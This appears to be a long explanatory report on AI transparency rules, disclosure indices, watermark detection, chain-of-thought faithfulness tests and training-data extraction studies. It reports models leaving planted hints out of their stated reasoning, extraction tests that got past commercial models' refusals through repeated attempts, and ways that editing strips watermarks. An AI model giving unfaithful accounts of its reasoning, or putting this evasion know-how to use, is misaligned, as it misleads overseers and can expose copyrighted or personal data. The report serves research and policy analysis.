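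Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not write reports, so the team searched public sources for information about them and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found relevant information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. The team combined the two searches and invited corrections, but a score of zero on an indicator for one of these companies may still mean only that nobody found the relevant information.

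### The December 2025 results

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is known for the most capable models. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

Companies disclose much more about some subjects than others, as these counts from Wan and colleagues show.

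| Subject | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use, and a log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with it | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
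| Overlap between training data and capability-test questions | 0 |

The last row matters most to anyone who relies on published scores, because of the risk of contamination. Even IBM doesn't provide this figure. The gap between capability tests and risk tests probably has a commercial explanation. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer.

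The privacy policies of Google, Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI also did not say whether the company removes a person's data from its training material when that person asks for deletion.

### Comparing one year with another

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024. Much of the fall came from changes in which companies were on the list, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. For the nine companies in both editions, the changes the team published imply an average fall of only five or six points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

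Even a fall of five or six points is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others harder. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports that year averaged 54 points, against 25 for the others. Part of that gap probably comes from a general reluctance to disclose, and part comes from facts that no outsider could have found.

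The rise from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 has a similar problem. In 2023 the team used only information that was already public, but in 2024 companies could include new information in their reports, and they did so on nearly 17 indicators on average.

Changes in a company's answer to the same question are better evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta still gave the type of its chips but no longer gave the number. These are real losses of information, but too few to support a figure for the whole industry.

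The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, judging by Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). It covers models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so its scores are a poor guide to what either company discloses about its current products.

### Documents the law requires

European and Californian law now require some of these disclosures. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and the Code of Practice includes a form for this. The form covers the model's architecture and size, its licence, the training process, the origin and selection of the data, computing power and energy use. Each field is marked for the European AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Regulators see their part only when they ask for it. The Code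 encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but cannot force them to publish it.

The Act also requires every provider to publish a separate summary of its training data. Under the AI Office's template, the provider must name the large public datasets it used, its web crawlers, and the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower share for small companies. It must also say whether it used data from its users or text generated by other models, and how it respected website owners who had opted out. The provider gives the amount of data only in broad bands, and one band for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

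The owner of a news site could compare such a summary with the site's server logs. If the site's domain is listed, the company has admitted taking its content. If it isn't, the company may have taken nothing, taken too little to reach the top 10%, or obtained the articles through somebody else's dataset. The logs would identify the company's crawler only if it used its real name.

Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

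The deadline is the easiest part to enforce. In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Google had published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model to the public as a "preview", and that one governance expert called the document "meager". Today the delay would probably break SB 53, because the law exempts access only when it is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The law does much less to prevent a meagre document, because it requires a summary of the results but doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be.

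| Document | Who can read it | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation form | Regulators on request; companies building on the model see some fields | Licence, release date, types of input and output | Origin of the data, computing power, energy use |
| EU summary of training data | Anyone | Whether it follows the template; whether a named dataset exists; whether a named crawler visited a given site | Whether the list is complete; use of customers' data; amount of data |
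| SB 53 transparency report | Anyone | Publication date, languages, restrictions, whether the contact works | Results of risk assessments, and how much freedom outside evaluators had |

Wan and colleagues expect the European summary to raise scores in future editions, and they matched their indicators to its categories. So far, signing the Code has only weakly predicted a company's score. Signatories scored 11 points more than other companies in 2025, but only about four points more if IBM is excluded. Mistral signed in full and scored 18. The 2025 scores came too early to test the Code fairly, because the companies had only just signed and penalties under the Act were not due to start until August 2026.

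### Grades for safety practice

The Transparency Index measures disclosure, not safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess safety itself. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute bases its safety grades mainly on public documents, plus a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

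Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Several others give companies credit for completing paperwork or taking positions. In the information sharing area, a company gains credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Endorsing it gives the public no information about how a company tests its models.

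No company finished above another that had a higher grade for information sharing. Meta came fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because of its documents, testing and governance. Both Chinese companies got a C- in the area that contains the safety benchmarks, while Meta got a D-. That area also covers privacy, military use and past incidents, so the grade doesn't only reflect how models behave.

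There is a decent argument for grading companies on what they disclose. A company that publishes its risk tests has at least run some, and it gives critics evidence to use against it. If an index lowered grades for alarming results but not for publishing none, companies would have a reason to publish nothing. But the overall grades are a poor guide for a buyer who wants the model least likely to do harm.

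Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, found in 2025 that major developers rarely ran standardised evaluations of safety and fairness. The 2026 edition counts 362 recorded AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). It also reports the fall in transparency from 58 to 40, but those figures come from the Transparency Index and are not a second measurement. Wan and colleagues still provide the clearest count of missing safety results. They found that 12 of 13 companies published capability results but only four published the results of risk tests at release.

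### Whether the statement is true

All these exercises can show that a developer has made a specific statement, but they can seldom show that it is true. IBM earned a point for reporting its Granite model's scores on seven kinds of harm, where a higher score is better. The lowest was 0.81, for leaking personal information. A score of 0.31 would have earned the same point, as would an invented score that nobody caught. The results are also labelled Granite 3.0, although the index lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3, so it is unclear which version they describe.

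Sometimes a reader can test figures against each other. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations for training, as well as the 1.2 trillion tokens of data. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token, a model that saw all the data once should have about 83 billion weights:

6 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁰

If a company reported a very different number of weights, it would need to explain the discrepancy. This check catches careless errors and clumsy lies, but a company that invented all three figures could easily make them agree.

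A true statement can also mislead. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse-gas emissions by one accounting method and none by another, which credits the company for buying renewable energy. Both figures may be correct, but a company that published only the second would tell the public much less.

Disclosure makes lying riskier because an employee, a court or a regulator with access to the records can disprove a specific claim, such as a claim that an outside laboratory tested a model for two weeks before release. SB 53 adds a legal risk by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A specific disclosure is therefore some evidence even before anyone verifies it, and it is stronger evidence when the company thinks somebody is likely to check.

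IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems that an engineers' association completed in 2021, sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. For users, a manual is enough for level 1, while level 3 requires a way to ask the system why it has just done something and get an immediate answer. This suits a care robot that keeps a reliable record of its decisions. A chatbot will answer fluently whether or not the answer is accurate, so it could appear to reach level 3 without meeting the standard's definition of transparency, which includes honesty. Separate levels would still be useful for frontier models, because an investigator needs details that would not help a user.

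### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic gave the same explanation for leaving 27 indicators unanswered, that the information is proprietary. Google gave more detailed reasons for the 30 it declined. It said that details of its training data could help people plant harmful material there, that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets, and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. It also argued that rivals could combine several harmless-looking figures to work out how it builds its models.

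The calculation for AI21 Labs suggests that Google's argument has some merit. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third. If a company publishes figures that outsiders can check against each other, a competitor can use the same relationship to estimate a figure the company left out.

Wan and colleagues reply that secrecy can't be necessary, because developers vary so much in what they disclose. IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They also note that eight companies describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both give security as a reason for withholding other information.

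The security example is persuasive, but IBM's is less so. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a rival would gain much less from copying it than from copying a leading Claude or Gemini model. IBM also sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Openness about data is rare even among companies that release their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, but a publicly funded consortium doesn't have to protect a lead over competitors.

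Copyright gives companies another motive to withhold their training sources. Anthropic settled one case over training data for $1.5 billion, and a company that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. The risk to the company is real, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, since people with a possible claim are among those who most need to know the sources.

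Confidential disclosure to a regulator answers most of Google's objection, because the regulator doesn't sell models. Under the EU rules, the AI Office can ask for the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power, and do the same calculation in private. This is much less useful to an independent researcher, or to an author who wants to know whether a company trained on her books, because they would have to trust that the Office had asked for the information and checked the answers.

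## Checking marks on AI-made content and a model's account of its reasoning

Some transparency demands concern what a system produces, so a company can't meet them by publishing documents. Europe and California now require developers to mark AI-made content. Neither has a comparable rule for a model's account of its own reasoning, though researchers have tested such accounts since at least 2023.

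### The duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies that use these systems must label deepfakes. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that they must also label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

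The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* says the maximum fine is the same as for breaches of Article 55, and warns that national authorities may interpret Article 50 differently.

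The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides the detail. Like the code for general-purpose models, it is voluntary but gives signatories an accepted way to show compliance. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. For images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs, the code normally requires both a signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages of 200 tokens or fewer (about 150 words) don't need one.

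The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942) covers images, video and audio but not text. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment, and applies to services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible label and supply a public detection tool. Where feasible, the hidden disclosure must contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier (Mayer Brown, 2025). From 1 January 2027, platforms that host generative systems must not knowingly offer any that leave out the required disclosures.

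### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number normally determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark replaces this random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text fits them. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and the general idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

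In a simplified version, the key gives every candidate word a score between 0 and 1 that also depends on the words before it. If the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", it picks the one with the higher score. Words picked this way score 2/3 on average, because that is the average of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Words in text written without the key score 1/2 on average. The detector flags a passage if its mean score is above a threshold.

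A watermark detector has two error rates to control. The true positive rate is the share of marked passages that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other passages that it flags by mistake. With *n* such choices, a threshold of about

0.5 + 2.33 × √(1 / 12*n*)

produces false positives 1% of the time. The detector would then catch about 75% of marked passages containing 25 choices, and 98% of those containing 50.

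Most words leave the model less freedom than this. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is correct, and such a forced word scores 1/2 on average with or without a watermark. If the same 50 choices were mixed with 150 forced words, a detector that averaged all 200 scores would catch only about 38% of marked passages. The mark is therefore weaker in factual prose, computer code, and text that the model has only proofread.

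Some critics say that interfering with word choice must make the writing worse. In the simplified version, "overcast" and "grey" still come up half the time each, so a single answer shows no loss. Anthropic also cites a Google DeepMind test in which users rated watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers about equally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code. She says quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers.

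With signed metadata, the software attaches a note to the file saying which tool made it, along with a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, and the check doesn't depend on statistics. Many companies, including camera makers, use an open standard for this called C2PA. If someone alters the note, the signature no longer matches, so false positives should be very rare unless someone steals the key. But a screenshot doesn't contain the note. OpenAI puts both signed metadata and a watermark on images because the watermark may survive when the metadata is lost, though the watermark carries less information.

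### What editing does to the mark

OpenAI presented its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. The company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* acknowledges that text watermarking is an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI set its detector to a false positive rate of 1%. Desmarais reports results from two separate tests in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*.

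| Passage | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| First test: 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| First test: 400 tokens, unedited | 95% |
| Second test: 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| Second test: 400 tokens, 10% of words swapped for synonyms | 66% |
| Second test: 400 tokens, up to 25% of words swapped | 17% |

The detector misses one in five unedited marked passages at about the shortest length the European code covers. Light editing weakens the signal a lot because each score depends on the preceding words as well as the word itself. If a score depended on a word and the four before it, changing 10% of words at random would leave 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores intact. Changing 25% would leave 24%. A thorough paraphrase changes more words than that and would probably remove most of the signal.

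Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark give no error rates. The company says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely but that replacing every word will. Users can also avoid the mark without editing. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models may not apply it reliably if the user changes certain settings, such as "temperature", which controls how random the word choice is. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can usually leave out its watermark.

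A text watermark is therefore best at catching people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI or won't make the effort to. That still has some value, since a lot of machine-made text probably goes online with little or no editing. But it gives weak protection against a determined propagandist, so a regulator who wanted that protection would need a different test.

### How often a flag is right

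Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half the time it flags a text if few texts are marked. For example, if 100 of 10,000 texts are marked, a detector that catches 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others would flag 90 marked texts and 99 unmarked ones.

| AI-made texts in the pile | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 900 | 90 | 91% |
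| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but the second has far more human writing for it to flag by mistake. If everyone in the smaller group had swapped a quarter of the words, and detection fell to 17% as in OpenAI's test, there would be 17 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so only 15% of the flags would be correct.

A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more AI-made text. In the simplified watermark with 50 free choices, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers detection from 98% to about 89%. If one text in a hundred were AI-made, about 90% of flags would then be correct. A school that might punish a pupil should accept the lower detection rate, while a researcher estimating how much of the web is AI-made might not need to.

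"AI-made" in these examples means made by the company whose detector is being used, because each company has its own key. Someone who doesn't know which model to suspect has to try several detectors, and the false alarms add up. Ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of human texts. In the first row of the table, that means about 860 false alarms, nearly as many as the correct flags. Signatories to the European code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One permitted method, a public signpost in the content that identifies the right detector, would avoid most of these false alarms. Sending every text to every detector would still produce them unless each company lowered its false positive rate.

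Correctly detecting a watermark doesn't prove who wrote a text. When Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though a person wrote the original. Anthropic says the watermark can't be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A teacher who gets a positive result therefore still has to ask the pupil how the essay was written.

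### Passing the marking test

The European code requires companies to report how accurately their detectors work on content of different lengths and kinds, including material from other sources. They must repeat the measurements after the content is changed, such as by cropping, paraphrase and translation. They must also consider attacks, such as copying a mark onto content the system did not make.

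The code doesn't set a passing score. It calls for "low error rates" and a high level of reliability, in line with the state of the art. Its glossary defines the error rate as the chance of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. The code also requires companies to measure how well the detector finds real marks, so a regulator needn't accept such a result, but the definition should also have covered failures to flag AI-generated content. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own.

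As Desmarais notes, it is therefore unclear whether textGrain complies. A regulator could settle this with a rule such as "On 400-token passages with 10% of words replaced by synonyms, the detector finds at least 70% of marks and flags no more than 1% of texts published before 2020." OpenAI's detector, at 66%, would fail this rule but would pass if the required share of marks were 60%. These thresholds are invented, and a serious proposal would need to specify how the tester picks the words to replace. The old texts are easy to find, and the code already requires signatories to give regulators access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request.

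The Commission has a fair case for leaving out a pass mark for now. Xiang Li, a co-author of the textGrain technical report, told Desmarais that the difficulty with short passages is a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. A pass mark that no company could reach would penalize companies for a mathematical limit. But the Commission could still publish a provisional figure with a review date.

Members of the public can't run the test on text themselves, so for now a reader who wants an article checked has to find an expert with access. Anthropic offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some business customers. Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* reports that OpenAI approves users of its detector case by case. The code permits restricted access while text detectors remain unreliable, and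 the restriction may stop people from editing a text repeatedly until the detector no longer flags it.

### Testing a model's stated reasoning

A model's chain of thought is "faithful" if the written steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that the internal process is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

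The best-known way to test a model's account of its reasoning is to plant a hint. The tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without the hint and once with it. The hint points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester then checks whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues. They tried six types of hint and counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The 2025 figures may not carry over to newer models, because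 both tested models are now old and OpenAI has described the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, as harder to monitor.

The percentage depends on how the tester counts. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 60 of them, a rate of 30%. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, and if 20 of those switches would have happened anyway, the hint caused only 180. The rate is then 33%, assuming all 60 mentions belong to those 180. The tester must also decide whether "C seems plausible, as the question suggests" counts as a mention. Two careful graders could disagree and report different scores for the same model.

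Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. However, the test used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's result, since a model can mention hints more often than its predecessors and still omit most of them.

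METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be very informative despite these omissions. A model can easily use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a complicated calculation to complete it. If so, the hint test understates how informative written reasoning is on the long, difficult tasks that worry safety researchers most. The argument is persuasive for work a model can't do without notes, but it is little help in finding out whether a prejudice influenced a simple yes-or-no decision.

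Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps may not have determined it. But a model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 56 can recover from a planted error, and its original explanation may still have been sound. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general objection, that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and may reveal little about its internal workings.

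Planted hints are also artificial, and a model may recognise them as part of a test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* instead uses ordinary questions and looks for a sign of unfaithfulness, which is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions. If a model answers "yes" both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the same question with the rivers reversed, and gives plausible reasons each time, at least one set of reasons can't be the real explanation. The study found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

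A requirement would also have to specify which text it covers, because the reasoning a model writes before it answers can differ from the explanation in the answer. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the difference in models with downloadable weights. Some commercial products show users only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside tester would need the developer's cooperation to examine the original.

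### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, which could show whether a stated reason is true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when they asked how it had done this, it wrongly said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

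That is stronger evidence than a hint test can provide, but only about one kind of sum. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Such a method can sometimes show that a particular explanation is false. Certifying that a model's explanations are generally true would require a method that works on nearly all prompts, and evidence that it misses nothing important.

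Testers could also use a probe, which takes fewer resources. It is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal numbers. A tester could train one on cases with and without planted hints and see whether it detects when a hint changed the answer. Like a watermark detector, the probe would have true and false positive rates, and a regulator could set a pass mark for them. But the tester can check the probe's results only because they planted the hints, so high accuracy on these cases wouldn't show that the probe can recognise a cause nobody thought to plant.

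Marking is much closer to being a testable requirement than explanation is, because a regulator can generate marked texts, collect human ones and count the detector's errors. The main thing missing is an agreed limit on errors. Researchers still disagree about what to count when they test a model's explanations. Both models in Anthropic's 2025 study would have failed a legal requirement to mention 95% of planted hints, and such a requirement might simply lead developers to train their models to mention hints. For now it would be safer to require developers to run a named test and publish the result with the full method, and to forbid them from advertising a model's written reasoning as a true record of how it reached its answer.

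## Measuring whether training data can be recovered from a model

Researchers have two ways to test the demand that a model not leak the personal data in its training set. In extraction, a tester tries to get the model to output passages of its training data. In membership inference, the tester judges from the model's behaviour whether a particular record was in that data.

### How an extraction test works

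The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50, word for word. Developers often publish results of this kind when they release a model. They usually make one attempt per passage, with the model always picking the most likely next token.

A single attempt can miss a passage that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row, then ranked it second. A model that always picks the top token makes an error at that point and doesn't return to the passage. With the random sampling that chatbots normally use, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

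They therefore measure a probability instead of a yes or no. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a passage with *q* = 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If a developer tried once to extract a passage from a model and a critic tried 3,000 times, they would probably report opposite results. A claim that nobody could extract something therefore can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

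The tester doesn't always have to make all the attempts. *q* is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 correct tokens, so the tester can calculate it with one pass through the model. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the calculated and observed rates matched. But commercial services don't usually show users these probabilities, so an outsider testing one has to make the attempts.

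### Books recovered from models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran this test on 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if *q* was at least 0.1%.

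Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised a few famous books almost completely. This table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data.

| Chance of success per attempt | Share of *Harry Potter* covered | Share of *Sandman Slim* covered |
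|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% | 75.44% | 0.28% |
| At least 50% | 43.26% | 0.12% |

The model could reproduce nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book from only its first few words, but its extraction rate across randomly chosen passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. A developer could truthfully publish that average without revealing that the model contained all of George Orwell's *1984*.

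To show that the model wasn't producing the right words by luck, the researchers also ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. These books served as a negative control, a case where real success should be impossible. In one of them, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Other studies have not tested models on books missing from the original training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises one that fine-tuned models to expand summaries into prose and then reported how much of various books the models reproduced. That study changed the fine-tuning data as a check, but without testing such books, it is hard to tell how much of the overlap came from memory and how much from the summary in the prompt.

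Some researchers have argued that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can complete text they never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) replies that the supposedly unseen texts in those researchers' experiments included near-copies of the training data. A model that completes a line of the US Constitution was almost certainly trained on that line. This answer is good for famous passages but weaker for short or predictable strings, which a model could guess correctly.

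In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in August and September 2025 by supplying the opening of a book and repeatedly asking the model to continue it. They didn't know what was in the training data, so they counted only near-verbatim stretches of the book of at least 100 words, which are too long to be a coincidence. These are the results for *Harry Potter*.

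| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the testers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes, after 258 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, after 5,179 attempts |

If the testers had stopped at 1,000 attempts, they would have recorded GPT-4.1 as fully resistant. It also refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4% may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorised. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported their best run. They chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. All four models are now old, but the results show that a commercial product's safeguards don't necessarily prevent extraction.

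### Why personal data are harder to test

The findings of the book studies apply only partly to personal data, because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. A famous novel is copied and quoted all over the internet, while a private person's address may appear only once. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. People can't infer much about their own records from so wide a range.

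Personal data are also short, so a model can sometimes get them right without having memorized them. A model that has learned how a company forms its email addresses can give an employee's address without ever having seen it, whereas it is very unlikely to produce 100 words of *Harry Potter* by accident. A random guess at the last four digits of a phone number would be right once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can see the token probabilities could rank the true ending against the other 9,999. If the true one comes first, luck is an unlikely explanation for that person, although in a test of 10,000 people we would expect one such result from luck alone.

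Exact matching can miss leaks too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the measurement to near-copies, which helps when a model changes a comma or a word. It doesn't help much when a model has learned from a court record that a man went bankrupt and states it in different words, although the leak would be just as serious for him.

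A low success rate also gives less protection to data that an attacker can verify. A reader who wanted a free novel would not make 3,000 requests for each paragraph, but someone after a card number might, because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, they can often check elsewhere which of the answers is real.

Emails are closer to personal data than novels are. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. It compared 10,000 passages in the training data, from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, with 10,000 from an email collection outside the training data. The model reconstructed the Enron passages more readily. This is reasonable evidence of memorisation, but the second collection was compiled for research on spam, so the kind of email may explain some of the difference.

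### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive even if nobody can recover the text. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of its cancer patients, anyone who can show that a woman's notes were included learns that she was diagnosed with cancer.

A model usually predicts text from its training data a little better than new text. However, some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, so a good score alone proves little. The strongest tests deal with this by using reference models. The tester trains many models similar to the target, about half of them with the record and half without it, and measures how well each predicts the record. The tester then checks which group the target resembles. In one leading method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, the tester fits a bell curve to each group's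 scores and calculates

likelihood of the target's score if the record was in ÷ likelihood if it was out

A ratio of 10 means that the target's score is ten times as likely if the record was in the training data.

Because this requires so much training, most researchers had tried only weaker versions on language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to a billion weights each. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

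When the researchers trained the target models in the normal way, with one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. Repetition raised the AUC, which reached 0.797 for a model that went through its data ten times. Many of the results for individual records would have changed if the researchers had fed in the training data in a different order.

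The AUC is a poor pass mark for privacy because it averages over everyone. A hypothetical test that is certain about 1% of members and guesses about the rest can have the same AUC as one whose scores follow a bell curve and are slightly higher on average for every member.

| Test | AUC | True positive rate when 1 in 1,000 non-members is flagged | True positive rate when 1 in 100,000 is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
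| Certain about 1% of members | 0.505 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
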